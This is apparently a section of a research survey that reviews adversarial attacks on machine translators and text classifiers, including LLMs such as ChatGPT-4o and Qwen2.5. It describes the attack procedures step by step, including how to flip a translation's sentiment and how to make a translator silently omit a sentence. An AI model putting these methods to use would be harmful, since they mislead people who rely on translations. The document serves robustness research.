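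## 2023 to 2024: substitutions that change the class of a translation

WSLS, TransFool and most other attacks are designed to lower a score such as BLEU. ACT (Altering Class of Translation), by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, is designed to change the class of the translation. For example, the attacker replaces words in a positive film review so that the English still means much the same but the translation is negative. A separate classifier for the target language determines the translation's class.

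Comparing classes avoids some of the problems with reference translations. If "Oregon" is changed to "Quebec" in a news story, the original reference is no longer correct, but the story is still on the same topic, and its translation should be too. If the altered sentence stays in its class but its translation changes class, the translation model has probably made a mistake. ACT therefore needs a class label for each original sentence instead of a human translation, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues could test it on ordinary classification datasets.

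The argument depends on the English really staying in its class and on the classifier labelling the translation correctly. The test also misses many serious errors, because a translation that gives the wrong dose of a medicine or drops half a claim about Oregon usually stays in its class.

### Two attacks built for classifiers

ACT modifies two existing attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler and BAE, using the versions in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack toolkit. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which works as follows:

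1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out common function words.
2. For the highest-ranked word, find up to 50 close neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms.
3. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech, and any that make the whole sentence too dissimilar according to a sentence encoder.
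4. If any remaining candidate flips the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the confidence most, and go on to the next word.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. On film reviews, TextFooler cut a classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

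*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words in a similar way but takes its candidates from a masked language model. In the paper's example, "The restaurant service was poor", an attack that ignores context might replace "poor" with "broke", while a masked language model is more likely to suggest "terrible". But the model may also suggest "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so BAE filters the candidates with a sentence encoder. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that this filter is weak.

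Both attacks need a confidence score to guide them. ACT gets this score by running its own classifier on each translation, and the attacker still needs only black-box access to the translator.

### Fooling the translator and not the classifier

An attacker could run TextFooler on the translator and the classifier as one system, but many of the successes would be the classifier's mistakes. In one case, TextFooler changed "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting". The French translation was accurate, but the classifier labelled it positive.

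ACT tries to prevent this with two stopping conditions, both of which must hold. Let y be the translation of the original sentence, y′ the translation of the altered one, and z the original class. The classifier gives each class i a logit w′ᵢ, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. The conditions are

BLEU(y, y′) < 0.4

max w′ᵢ − w′_z > 2, where the maximum is over all classes i other than z

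The BLEU condition requires the translation to have changed a lot. If the label flips while the translation stays nearly the same, the classifier is probably at fault. The logit condition requires the classifier to be confident in the new label. With two classes, a gap of at least 2 means the classifier gives the new label a probability of at least 88%. This excludes borderline cases, which a second classifier or a human reader might judge differently.

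Neither condition checks whether the translation is correct. In the "melancholy" example, the two French versions share only the word "et", so the accurate translation easily passes the BLEU condition, and only the logit condition could have excluded it.

ACT also changes how the attack ranks words. It scores a sentence x′ by

S(x′) = w′_z + 3 · BLEU(y, y′)

with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack deletes each word in turn, translates and classifies what remains, and ranks the words by how far S falls. Suppose that deleting one word lowers the logit by 1.0 and BLEU by 0.1, while deleting another lowers them by 0.4 and 0.5. The falls in S are 1.3 and 1.9, so ACT attacks the word with the larger effect on the translation. TextFooler's usual ranking would have started with the other one.

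### Results on film reviews

Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran their main test on Marian's English-to-French model with SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that average 17 words. They trained two French classifiers on machine-translated reviews, using one to guide the attack and the other to decide whether it had succeeded, so an attack that fooled only the first did not count. This precaution is sensible, but two classifiers trained on the same translations may share some weaknesses.

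| Attack | Class changed | BLEU between the two translations | Source similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | 2.14% | 41.83 | 0.60 | 35.56% |
| kNN | 8.95% | 50.95 | 0.78 | 30.46% |
| TransFool | 10.21% | 44.90 | 0.85 | 20.86% |
| ACT with BAE | 38.08% | 45.72 | 0.85 | 15.16% |
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.23% | 29.66 | 0.84 | 21.19% |

ACT changed the class about four times as often as TransFool, even though the three older attacks had access to the translator's gradients. Those attacks were not designed to change the class, though, so ACT isn't necessarily better at breaking translators in general. The comparison does show that ordinary damage to a translation seldom reverses its sentiment.

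The other columns seem to cover only the sentences whose class changed, which would be fewer than 20 for Seq2Sick. ACT with BAE averages 45.72 BLEU, which is odd because its stopping rule requires a score below 40 for every sentence. Calculating BLEU over the whole collection, instead of averaging sentence scores, might explain this.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, provides a fairer baseline. It uses the TextFooler version of ACT with different stopping conditions.

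| Stopping condition | Class changed | BLEU between the two translations | Source similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label changes | 28.12% | 58.16 | 0.89 |
| Logit gap above 2 | 37.70% | 52.19 | 0.87 |
| BLEU below 0.4 | 36.19% | 31.90 | 0.85 |
| Both ACT conditions | 40.23% | 29.66 | 0.84 |

Aiming to change the translation's class was enough to reach a 28.12% success rate, so most of ACT's lead over TransFool comes from that change in objective. Stricter conditions raise the success rate because the attack keeps replacing words until the second classifier is more likely to agree with the first. These extra replacements also move the source sentence further from the original.

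The success rate also depends on the attacker's classifier. It fell to 31.78% with a less accurate classifier downloaded from the internet and rose to 46.03% when two classifiers guided the attack. Changing the translation model under attack mattered less. ACT with TextFooler succeeded on 40.84% of the SST-2 sentences against Marian's English-to-German model and on 39.35% against mBART50 translating into French.

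### News topics

ACT did much worse on AG's News, a set of short news items labelled World, Sports, Business, or Science and Technology. The TextFooler version changed the class of 22.84% of the French translations and the BAE version 7.58%, compared with 3.30% for TransFool and 2.02% for kNN. The successful TextFooler sentences were also much less natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, was about seven times that of the originals, compared with three times on SST-2.

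The attack may be harder on the news items because they average 43 words, many of which indicate the topic, while a single adjective can determine the sentiment of a short review. Sadrizadeh and colleagues suggest that a larger number of classes makes the attack harder, but this is less likely because four classes give the attacker three wrong ones to aim for instead of one.

The published examples also show that a change in the assigned topic may have little to do with the translation error. In a story about cuts at O'Hare airport, ACT replaced "flights" with "boeing", and in the French translation, officials planned to cut 37 "sangliers" (wild boars). The classifier moved the story from Business to World, although the mistranslation hardly makes it less about business.

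### Queries and running time

The ACT paper gives no query counts in its main text or appendices. It cites the WSLS paper but does not compare ACT with WSLS, so it does not show which attack is more efficient.

ACT probably makes hundreds of queries per sentence. It uses one query per word to rank the words, and one more for each candidate that passes the filters. TextFooler averaged 166 queries when attacking a strong classifier on film reviews of about 20 words. ACT's goal is harder to meet, and its changes raised the running time from 17.17 to 26.54 seconds per sentence on two high-end graphics cards. The BAE version took 15.75 seconds.

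Attacks on longer sentences could require far more queries. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation* adapted TextFooler to remove one chosen word from a Chinese translation. Against a Transformer, this attack took an average of 1,466 queries on English sentences of about 36 words, even though it had already used gradients to rank the word positions.

### How human readers judged the translations

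Sadrizadeh and colleagues also checked whether people agreed that the sentiment had changed. They picked 80 successful SST-2 examples at random and showed the French translations to volunteers who were native or highly proficient speakers. Three volunteers labelled each translation positive or negative, and the majority label was used.

The paper reports that these labels matched the dataset's labels in 71.3% of cases. This is puzzling because the dataset's labels describe the original reviews, and with two classes, an attack succeeds when the translation gets the opposite label. Read literally, the figure means that people saw the original sentiment in 57 of the 80 translations and a changed sentiment in only 23.

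Yet the researchers conclude that most translations had the sentiment the classifier predicted. This is true only if the 71.3% measures agreement with the classifier, which is probably what they meant. Removing the classifier's mistakes would then lower the success rate from 40.23% to about 29%. On the literal reading, it would fall to about 12%.

The English sentences are another source of false successes. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran an English classifier on the altered reviews, only 72% kept their original class. If the other 28% really changed sentiment, a translation that changed with them may be correct. Requiring the English to keep its class lowered the success rate from 40.23% to 33.92%.

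Changes in the meaning of the English may also make the attack appear to transfer better than it does. Sentences created to attack Marian changed the class of 31.91% of mBART50's translations, not far below the rate on Marian itself. But if a substitution makes an English review negative, any good translator should preserve that change.

No one judged the English that ACT altered, because people had already evaluated TextFooler and BAE. That evidence is mixed. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that annotators recognised the correct sentiment in 90% to 96% of original reviews, depending on the dataset, but in only 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler and 84% to 85% of those altered by BAE's word replacements. Those attacks also stopped as soon as the label flipped, whereas ACT continues past that point.

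### From "entertaining" to "goofy"

In one example, ACT replaces "entertaining" with "goofy" in "a solidly entertaining little film". Marian translated the original accurately as "un petit film très divertissant", but it translated the altered version as "un petit film complètement dégueulasse" ("a completely disgusting little film").

"Goofy" is not a synonym of "entertaining". A film can be goofy and dull, and some readers would take the new sentence as faint praise. This is a poor adversarial example by Michel and colleagues' standard of preserved meaning. But the translation is clearly wrong, because nothing in the English justifies "dégueulasse". ACT's looser standard works here because most readers would probably still find the English review positive.

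The example would be more convincing if ACT had not changed the word that carries the sentiment. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks* shows how much this can matter. Its version of TextFooler appeared to remove a chosen word from 84.64% of translations, but in 60.84% of those cases it did so by removing the matching word from the English. The paper therefore proposes barring the attacker from changing that English word.

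A similar rule for ACT would exclude "goofy" but keep some of the best examples. In a review of a "startlingly unfunny comedy", ACT changed "the funniest thing in the world" to "the funniest one in the world". In mBART50's French translation, the comedy then became "étonnamment fun" (surprisingly fun). In another review, ACT changed "fact" to "circumstance" and "uses" to "used", and Marian translated the untouched word "stale" as "stable".

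### A parallel attack on sentiment

Raina and Gales (2023) developed a similar attack at the same time in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*. They delete each word in turn, translate the rest, and measure how much the translation's sentiment changes. They then replace the most influential words with synonyms from a lexical database. Besides the translations, the attacker needs only their own sentiment classifier and language model. Unlike basic ACT, the method requires a classifier to give the source the same sentiment before and after the attack.

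The attack targeted Facebook's 2019 competition models, two of which WSLS had also attacked. As the attack replaced more words, the share of translations with the desired sentiment rose by more than 30 percentage points from German into English and by less than 20 from Russian.

Human annotators agreed with the classifier on 89% of the translations from altered German sentences and 87% from altered Russian sentences, compared with 93% and 92% for unaltered sentences. These figures aren't comparable with ACT's 71.3%, because Raina and Gales sampled from all the translations, including those whose sentiment hadn't changed, while Sadrizadeh and colleagues sampled only successful attacks.

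Annotators were also close to chance at telling altered source sentences from real ones. For German and Russian, however, they had English machine translations, which can hide awkward wording. One altered German sentence contains "für die Beschluss", an obvious error of grammatical gender that arose because the attack replaced a feminine noun with a masculine one and left the article unchanged.

### A sentence left untranslated

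An attacker can also change a message by making the translator omit part of it. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) insert one word between two sentences so that the system translates only the first. In one example, they added "Although" before "the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone". Marian's French translation included the preceding sentence but omitted the one about the password.

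This attack inserts a word instead of replacing one, and it needs white-box access. It uses the translator's gradients to find 20 promising words, then a language model to pick the one that reads most naturally. An attack counts as successful if the output is within five token changes of the translation of the first sentence alone. Averaged over five hidden sentences, the success rate was 76% for Marian into French, 50% for Marian into German and 71% for mBART50 into French. Longer sentences were usually harder to hide, and the sentence about the password disappeared from only 14% of the German translations.

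The paper also shows DeepL, a commercial translator, omitting a sentence after the inserted word "this". A single example shows that a commercial system can fail this way, but not how often an attacker without access to gradients could cause the failure.

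## 2023 to 2026: attacks on commercial translators with few queries

In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues attacked DeepL, Google Translate and Yandex using only the text that these services return. They searched for meaningless Russian strings that a translator still turns into English words, rather than altering existing sentences. A later benchmark lists the attack under the name of its optimiser, PROTES.

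### Nonsense that becomes English

Each input is a string w of seven letters from the 33-letter Russian alphabet, which allows about 43 billion possibilities. The attacker submits w, reads the translation T(w), and calculates

P(w) = s(T(w)) − s(w) + penalty

where s is the perplexity that GPT-2, a small language model, gives to a text. P is low when the input looks like gibberish and the output looks like ordinary text. The penalty discourages translations that have fewer than five characters or contain certain symbols. GPT-2 runs on the attacker's own computer, so scoring a string takes only one query.

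PROTES keeps a probability for every possible string, stored in compressed form because a full list would be too long. In each round it draws 50 strings, has them translated, picks the five with the lowest P, and adjusts the probabilities so that strings like those five become more likely. Twenty rounds use up the budget of 1,000 queries.

DeepL translated "быелръъ" as "formerly", Yandex translated "здблоьп" as "hello", and Google translated "гяшрьнп" as "Gagarin". Not all of these results are serious mistakes. DeepL gave "former" for "быншийя", which is close to the Russian word "бывший", so it may have corrected a typing error. Google translated eleven of its 33 best strings as "Kommersant", and all eleven strings begin with ъ, the letter that the Russian newspaper Kommersant uses as its emblem. DeepL turned about 20 of its 33 best strings into meaningless Latin letters such as "gzcjcj",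 which is a sensible output for meaningless input.

It is also unclear how much the optimiser helped. In one published run on DeepL, the best P in each round averaged −24.0 over the first ten rounds and −25.7 over the last ten, so the results hardly improved. The paper does not compare them with results from random strings.

Chertkov and colleagues then ran the search again on sequences of seven strings taken from the 33 best. DeepL translated one of these as "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". The researchers picked the published examples by hand.

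Their last experiment comes closest to an ordinary adversarial attack. They joined 49 strings, had DeepL translate them into English, and then had it translate the English back into Russian. In four published examples, the Russian was badly wrong or missing. One came back as a phrase meaning "former employees of the company". These failures matter more because the researchers describe the English as meaningful, so a translator should be able to handle it. But they found such failures only on DeepL and did not measure how often they occur.

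The paper's introduction mentions a more worrying error, in which Facebook's translator turned the Arabic for "good morning" into "attack them" and a man was wrongly arrested. A search through random letters is unlikely to find errors in ordinary phrases like this one.

### A surrogate trained on 50 sentences

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* returns to altering real sentences. Its attack, TDOA (Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack), targets classifiers that have no fixed set of labels, and the researchers extend it to translation by treating every possible translation as a label. TDOA does its searching on a surrogate, as TransFool does, but the surrogate is a small text classifier instead of a translation model. The attack works like this:

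1. Submit 50 sentences to the victim and collect its outputs.
2. Convert each sentence and its output into vectors, join the two, and sort the 50 results into three clusters.
3. Train the classifier to predict a sentence's cluster from the source text alone.
4. For each sentence to be attacked, find the farthest cluster, meaning the one whose average vector is least similar to the sentence's own.
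5. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's probability for the farthest cluster rises. Rank the words by this rise.
6. Replace the words in that order, each time choosing the synonym that raises the probability most. Stop when the classifier assigns the sentence to a new cluster, or when the sentence's similarity to the original falls to 0.94 or lower.

The paper's example for classifiers is the sentence "Mike hate this awful food". Deleting "hate" and "awful" has the largest effect, so the attack starts with those words and replaces "hate" with "abhor".

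TDOA-1 submits one altered sentence to the victim, while TDOA-5 submits five. As with TransFool, the victim's responses do not guide the substitutions.

The attack is based on the idea that sentences in one cluster get similar outputs, so moving a sentence to another cluster should change its output. This makes sense for a sentiment classifier, where any change of label counts as a success, but it is less convincing for a translator. If a sentence changes cluster because its meaning has changed, a correct translation would change too, and the search does not favour sentences that the translator gets wrong.

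The classifier also has little training data. With 50 sentences, batches of 32 and three passes through the data, training updates its weights only six times. The TDOA paper reports that the surrogate helps against classifiers. For example, the average success rate against language models was 45.53% with the farthest cluster as the target and 37.05% without it. But the paper reports no such test for translation, so the damage there might come mostly from replacing words with synonyms, regardless of which words the surrogate selects. Substituting synonyms at random would have been a useful baseline.

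### The benchmark on Google, Ali and Baidu

The researchers compared TDOA with PROTES, TransFool and Morpheus (the search over word endings) on Google Translate, Baidu Translate and Alibaba's Ali Translate. The English sentences came from OPUS-100, a public collection of translated text. The table shows the average share of the BLEU score that each attack removed, along with the similarity and number of queries averaged over the three services.

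| Target language | Attack | Google | Ali | Baidu | Source similarity | Queries per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | PROTES | 20% | 38% | 36% | 0.68 | 40.4 |
| French | TransFool | 21% | 24% | 23% | 0.82 | 14.0 |
| French | Morpheus | 15% | 14% | 13% | 0.88 | 5.2 |
| French | TDOA-1 | 23% | 41% | 40% | 0.88 | 1 |
| French | TDOA-5 | 27% | 49% | 46% | 0.88 | 5 |
| Chinese | PROTES | 38% | 64% | 68% | 0.68 | 47.7 |
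| Chinese | TransFool | 41% | 57% | 54% | 0.83 | 9.1 |
| Chinese | Morpheus | 30% | 45% | 42% | 0.83 | 4.8 |
| Chinese | TDOA-1 | 41% | 57% | 57% | 0.87 | 1 |
| Chinese | TDOA-5 | 47% | 64% | 60% | 0.87 | 5 |

TDOA did at least as much damage as TransFool in all six comparisons, using a single altered sentence. It did not always beat PROTES. On Baidu into Chinese, PROTES removed 68% of the score and TDOA-5 removed 60%, and the two tied on Ali into Chinese. The 0.64 in the abstract's claim of "surpassing prior results by up to 0.64" is the score loss TDOA caused on Ali, not its lead over another attack.

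PROTES caused this damage by changing the source much more, with a similarity of only 0.67 on Baidu. Michel and colleagues' success score, which adds source similarity to the relative loss, would put TDOA-5 ahead there by 1.47 to 1.35. The TDOA paper does not explain how its researchers adapted PROTES, which originally built nonsense from scratch, to edit existing sentences. The results may therefore be weak evidence about the original attack.

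TransFool has a different disadvantage. It stops once BLEU has fallen far enough, so a comparison of average damage favours attacks that continue.

The chrF losses are another reason for doubt, because in every row and on every service they are within three percentage points of the BLEU losses. On mBART50 in 2023, WSLS and the relaxed optimisation attack lowered BLEU by more than twice as much as chrF, so near-equal losses across 30 measurements are surprising. They may result from how the researchers calculated the scores.

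TDOA's query counts also exclude the 50 sentences it submits to form the clusters. These raise TDOA-1's average only from 1 to 1.05 queries if the attacker has 1,000 sentences, but an attacker with one sentence needs 51 queries, more than PROTES averaged in five of the six tests.

The benchmark doesn't include WSLS, which needs well over a thousand queries per sentence and would have been slow and expensive to run on a commercial service. TDOA can't safely be ranked above WSLS by comparing each with TransFool. TDOA did at least as well as TransFool in this benchmark, which reports average damage, but TransFool's lead over WSLS on mBART50 was only in success rate.

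### Strict query limits for classifiers

Research on text classifiers has also moved towards small query budgets, and its methods might help a search like WSLS use fewer queries. Besides the sentence-by-sentence search described earlier, Belde and colleagues proposed a more general hybrid method. It splits the text into parts, keeps the part whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence most, and splits that part again. Once a part is shorter than a tenth of the text, the method tests single words. A dynamic version learns from other texts how many parts to use for each length.

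The savings vary between models. On long film reviews, splitting by sentence reduced the average number of queries from 593 to 428 for GPT-2, but for Llama 3 it took at least 436, compared with 430 for testing every word. The approach suits long texts, but most translation attacks work on single sentences. It also requires the classifier's confidence, but many online services return only a label.

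Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, introduced a method that needs only the label. It looks for a small group of words, the pivot set, that holds the label in place while other words change. For a candidate set S, it estimates

p_S = P(f(z) = f(x)), where z is a random variation of x that keeps every word in S

In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but not reliably enough. Keeping both "great" and "character" was reliable enough. To save queries, the search uses a bandit algorithm, which concentrates queries on the sets whose ranking is still uncertain. The attack then replaces the pivot words with close neighbours in a vector space adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms.

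With 100 queries per film review, PivotAttack changed BERT's label for 47.5% of reviews, compared with 41.3% for the next best attack. On a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5, the gap was smaller, at 32.1% to 30.0%. In a test on an older network, choosing the pivot words at random lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46%, so most of the attack's success did not depend on how it chose them.

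*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first replaces words with random synonyms until the classifier's label flips, then uses the remaining queries to bring the sentence closer to the original. It repeatedly proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words and decides partly by chance whether to query the new sentence. A sentence is more likely to be queried if it is fluent and similar to the original, and if the changed position has often been involved in earlier successes. Rejected sentences use no queries, so the attacker can consider many more sentences than the query limit would otherwise allow.

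On film reviews with 50 queries, LBA's successful attacks on BERT changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the next best method. With 150 queries, the figures were 12.1% and 14.4%. All five label-only attacks had the same success rate because they shared a random start. Ten volunteers read reviews altered with a budget of 100 queries and identified the correct sentiment 70.4% of the time. This was the best result of the five attacks, but it suggests that many of the changes affected the meaning.

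*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines three existing label-only attacks. It runs them in a fixed order, each starting from the original text, with a shared budget of 1,000 queries, and stops at the first acceptable success. A genetic algorithm chose the order using one model and one set of film reviews, and favoured attacks that succeed on different texts. The last attack is TextHacker, a local search from the university that produced WSLS.

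Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on short film reviews, the chain succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best single attack and 41.6% for a combination other researchers had built by hand. On questions from Yahoo, the paper reports that a chain of the three strongest single attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time, although its first attack, HQAAttack, succeeded 55.8% of the time on its own. This is hard to explain, because adding attacks after HQAAttack should not have lowered the success rate.

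### What could replace the label

To use these methods on a translator, an attacker needs a test for whether an attack succeeded. Earlier work on translation suggests several, none of which requires extra queries to the translator.

| Test of success | What the attacker needs | Main cause of false successes |
|---|---|---|
| The new translation has little in common with the old one | A threshold for BLEU or chrF | The change to the source correctly changes the translation |
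| The translation changes class | A classifier for the target language | The classifier is wrong, or the source has changed class too |
| The round-trip score falls | A back-translator | The back-translator makes a mistake or paraphrases |
| An automatic estimate of translation quality falls | A model trained to estimate quality | The estimate is wrong |

PivotAttack would be difficult to use with the first test. A film review often keeps its sentiment when most of its words are hidden, so a small set of pivot words can be enough to preserve the label. But hiding almost any word changes a translation, so no small pivot set could preserve the whole output. PivotAttack would work better with a coarser output, such as the translation's class, which ACT tries to change.

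If success means a low BLEU score, LBA's random start could succeed just by replacing enough words, even if the system translated every replacement correctly. The rest of the search would then refine a false success. A round-trip test would remove many of these cases, but LBA would still tend to keep those the back-translator got wrong.

The idea behind OASIS is easier to transfer because the attacks in a chain only have to share a test of success. An attacker could first submit sentences prepared with TransFool, then try different word endings with Morpheus, and run a slower search only on the sentences where both had failed. With a limit of 100 queries per sentence, the slower search could not be the original WSLS, because its greedy start alone would exceed that limit.

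Attacks on translation also have an advantage over label-only attacks, because a round-trip score can show that one substitution did more harm than another, while a label shows only whether it flipped. WSLS already uses its score this way. A version that needs fewer queries might combine that score with LBA's method of learning which positions have worked and rejecting weak candidates before querying the model with them.

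### Large language models as translators

*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called CEMA on two large language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5. CEMA targets systems that perform several tasks on the same text, such as classifying and translating it. It has much in common with TDOA, which had the same lead author.

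CEMA submits 100 sentences to the victim translator and uses the outputs to sort the sentences into two clusters. It then trains several classifiers to predict a sentence's cluster, each on a different 80% of the data. For each sentence, it runs three existing attacks against one of the classifiers. It discards the results that differ too much from the original sentence and selects the remaining one that fools the most classifiers.

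Two of the three attacks change only letters, and the third also substitutes words. In one example, "I love you" becomes "I lve you", "I lovz you" or "I like you". Only "I like you" is spelled correctly, and it weakens the meaning.

Across the two language models, the attack changed 36.15% of the classifications, and the translations had an average BLEU score of 0.43 and a minimum of 0.25. Wang and colleagues also attacked two commercial translators, whose scores are below. A lower score means more damage.

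| Service and target language | Source text | Morpheus | TransFool | CEMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, French | Film reviews | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Baidu, French | Twitter messages | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Ali, Chinese | Film reviews | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Ali, Chinese | Twitter messages | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

CEMA used 100 queries in total for each test, while Morpheus and TransFool used between 25,416 and 107,075. Unlike TDOA's figures, CEMA's total includes the sentences used to form the clusters.

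The reviews and messages come from classification datasets without human translations, so BLEU presumably compares each new translation with the system's translation of the original sentence. A score of 1 would then mean that the translation did not change. The language models' scores average 0.43, compared with 0.27 for the four CEMA scores in the table, so the language models' translations seem to have changed less.

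But it is hard to tell how much of the drop in BLEU came from worse translations. A language model may word its translation differently each time it gets the same sentence, which would lower BLEU even without an attack. Correct translations of the altered sentences would lower it further. Submitting the unaltered sentences twice would have shown how much the translations vary without an attack, and bilingual readers could have counted the errors.

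Other tests in the paper cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation for CEMA's success, which is that the clusters capture deep properties of a text that many tasks share. The attack did about as well when they replaced the language-model vectors with one-hot codes, which don't show which words have similar meanings. The average BLEU score stayed between 0.21 and 0.22. Using three attacks instead of one lowered BLEU by 0.16, so much of the effect may come from having more altered sentences to choose from.

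The number of clusters affected results differently in the two papers. CEMA worked best with two clusters, and using four instead raised the average BLEU score from 0.16 to 0.41 on one pair of models and from 0.18 to 0.32 on another. TDOA became more successful against language-model classifiers as the number rose from two to four, but its altered sentences also became less similar to the originals.

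ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them. Newer models may cope better with CEMA's misspellings in particular. Wang and colleagues found that using a language model to correct errors in the altered text weakened the attack but did not stop it.

TDOA is closer to pure word substitution, but its paper tests language models only as classifiers. A single altered version of a Twitter message changed the emotion that GPT-4o assigned in 40.8% of cases and the emotion that GPT-4.1 assigned in 50.3%. When GPT-4o rewrote the messages before classification, these rates fell to 21.4% and 36.0%. The six possible emotions include both "joy" and "love", so a small shift in meaning could change the label without the model making a mistake.
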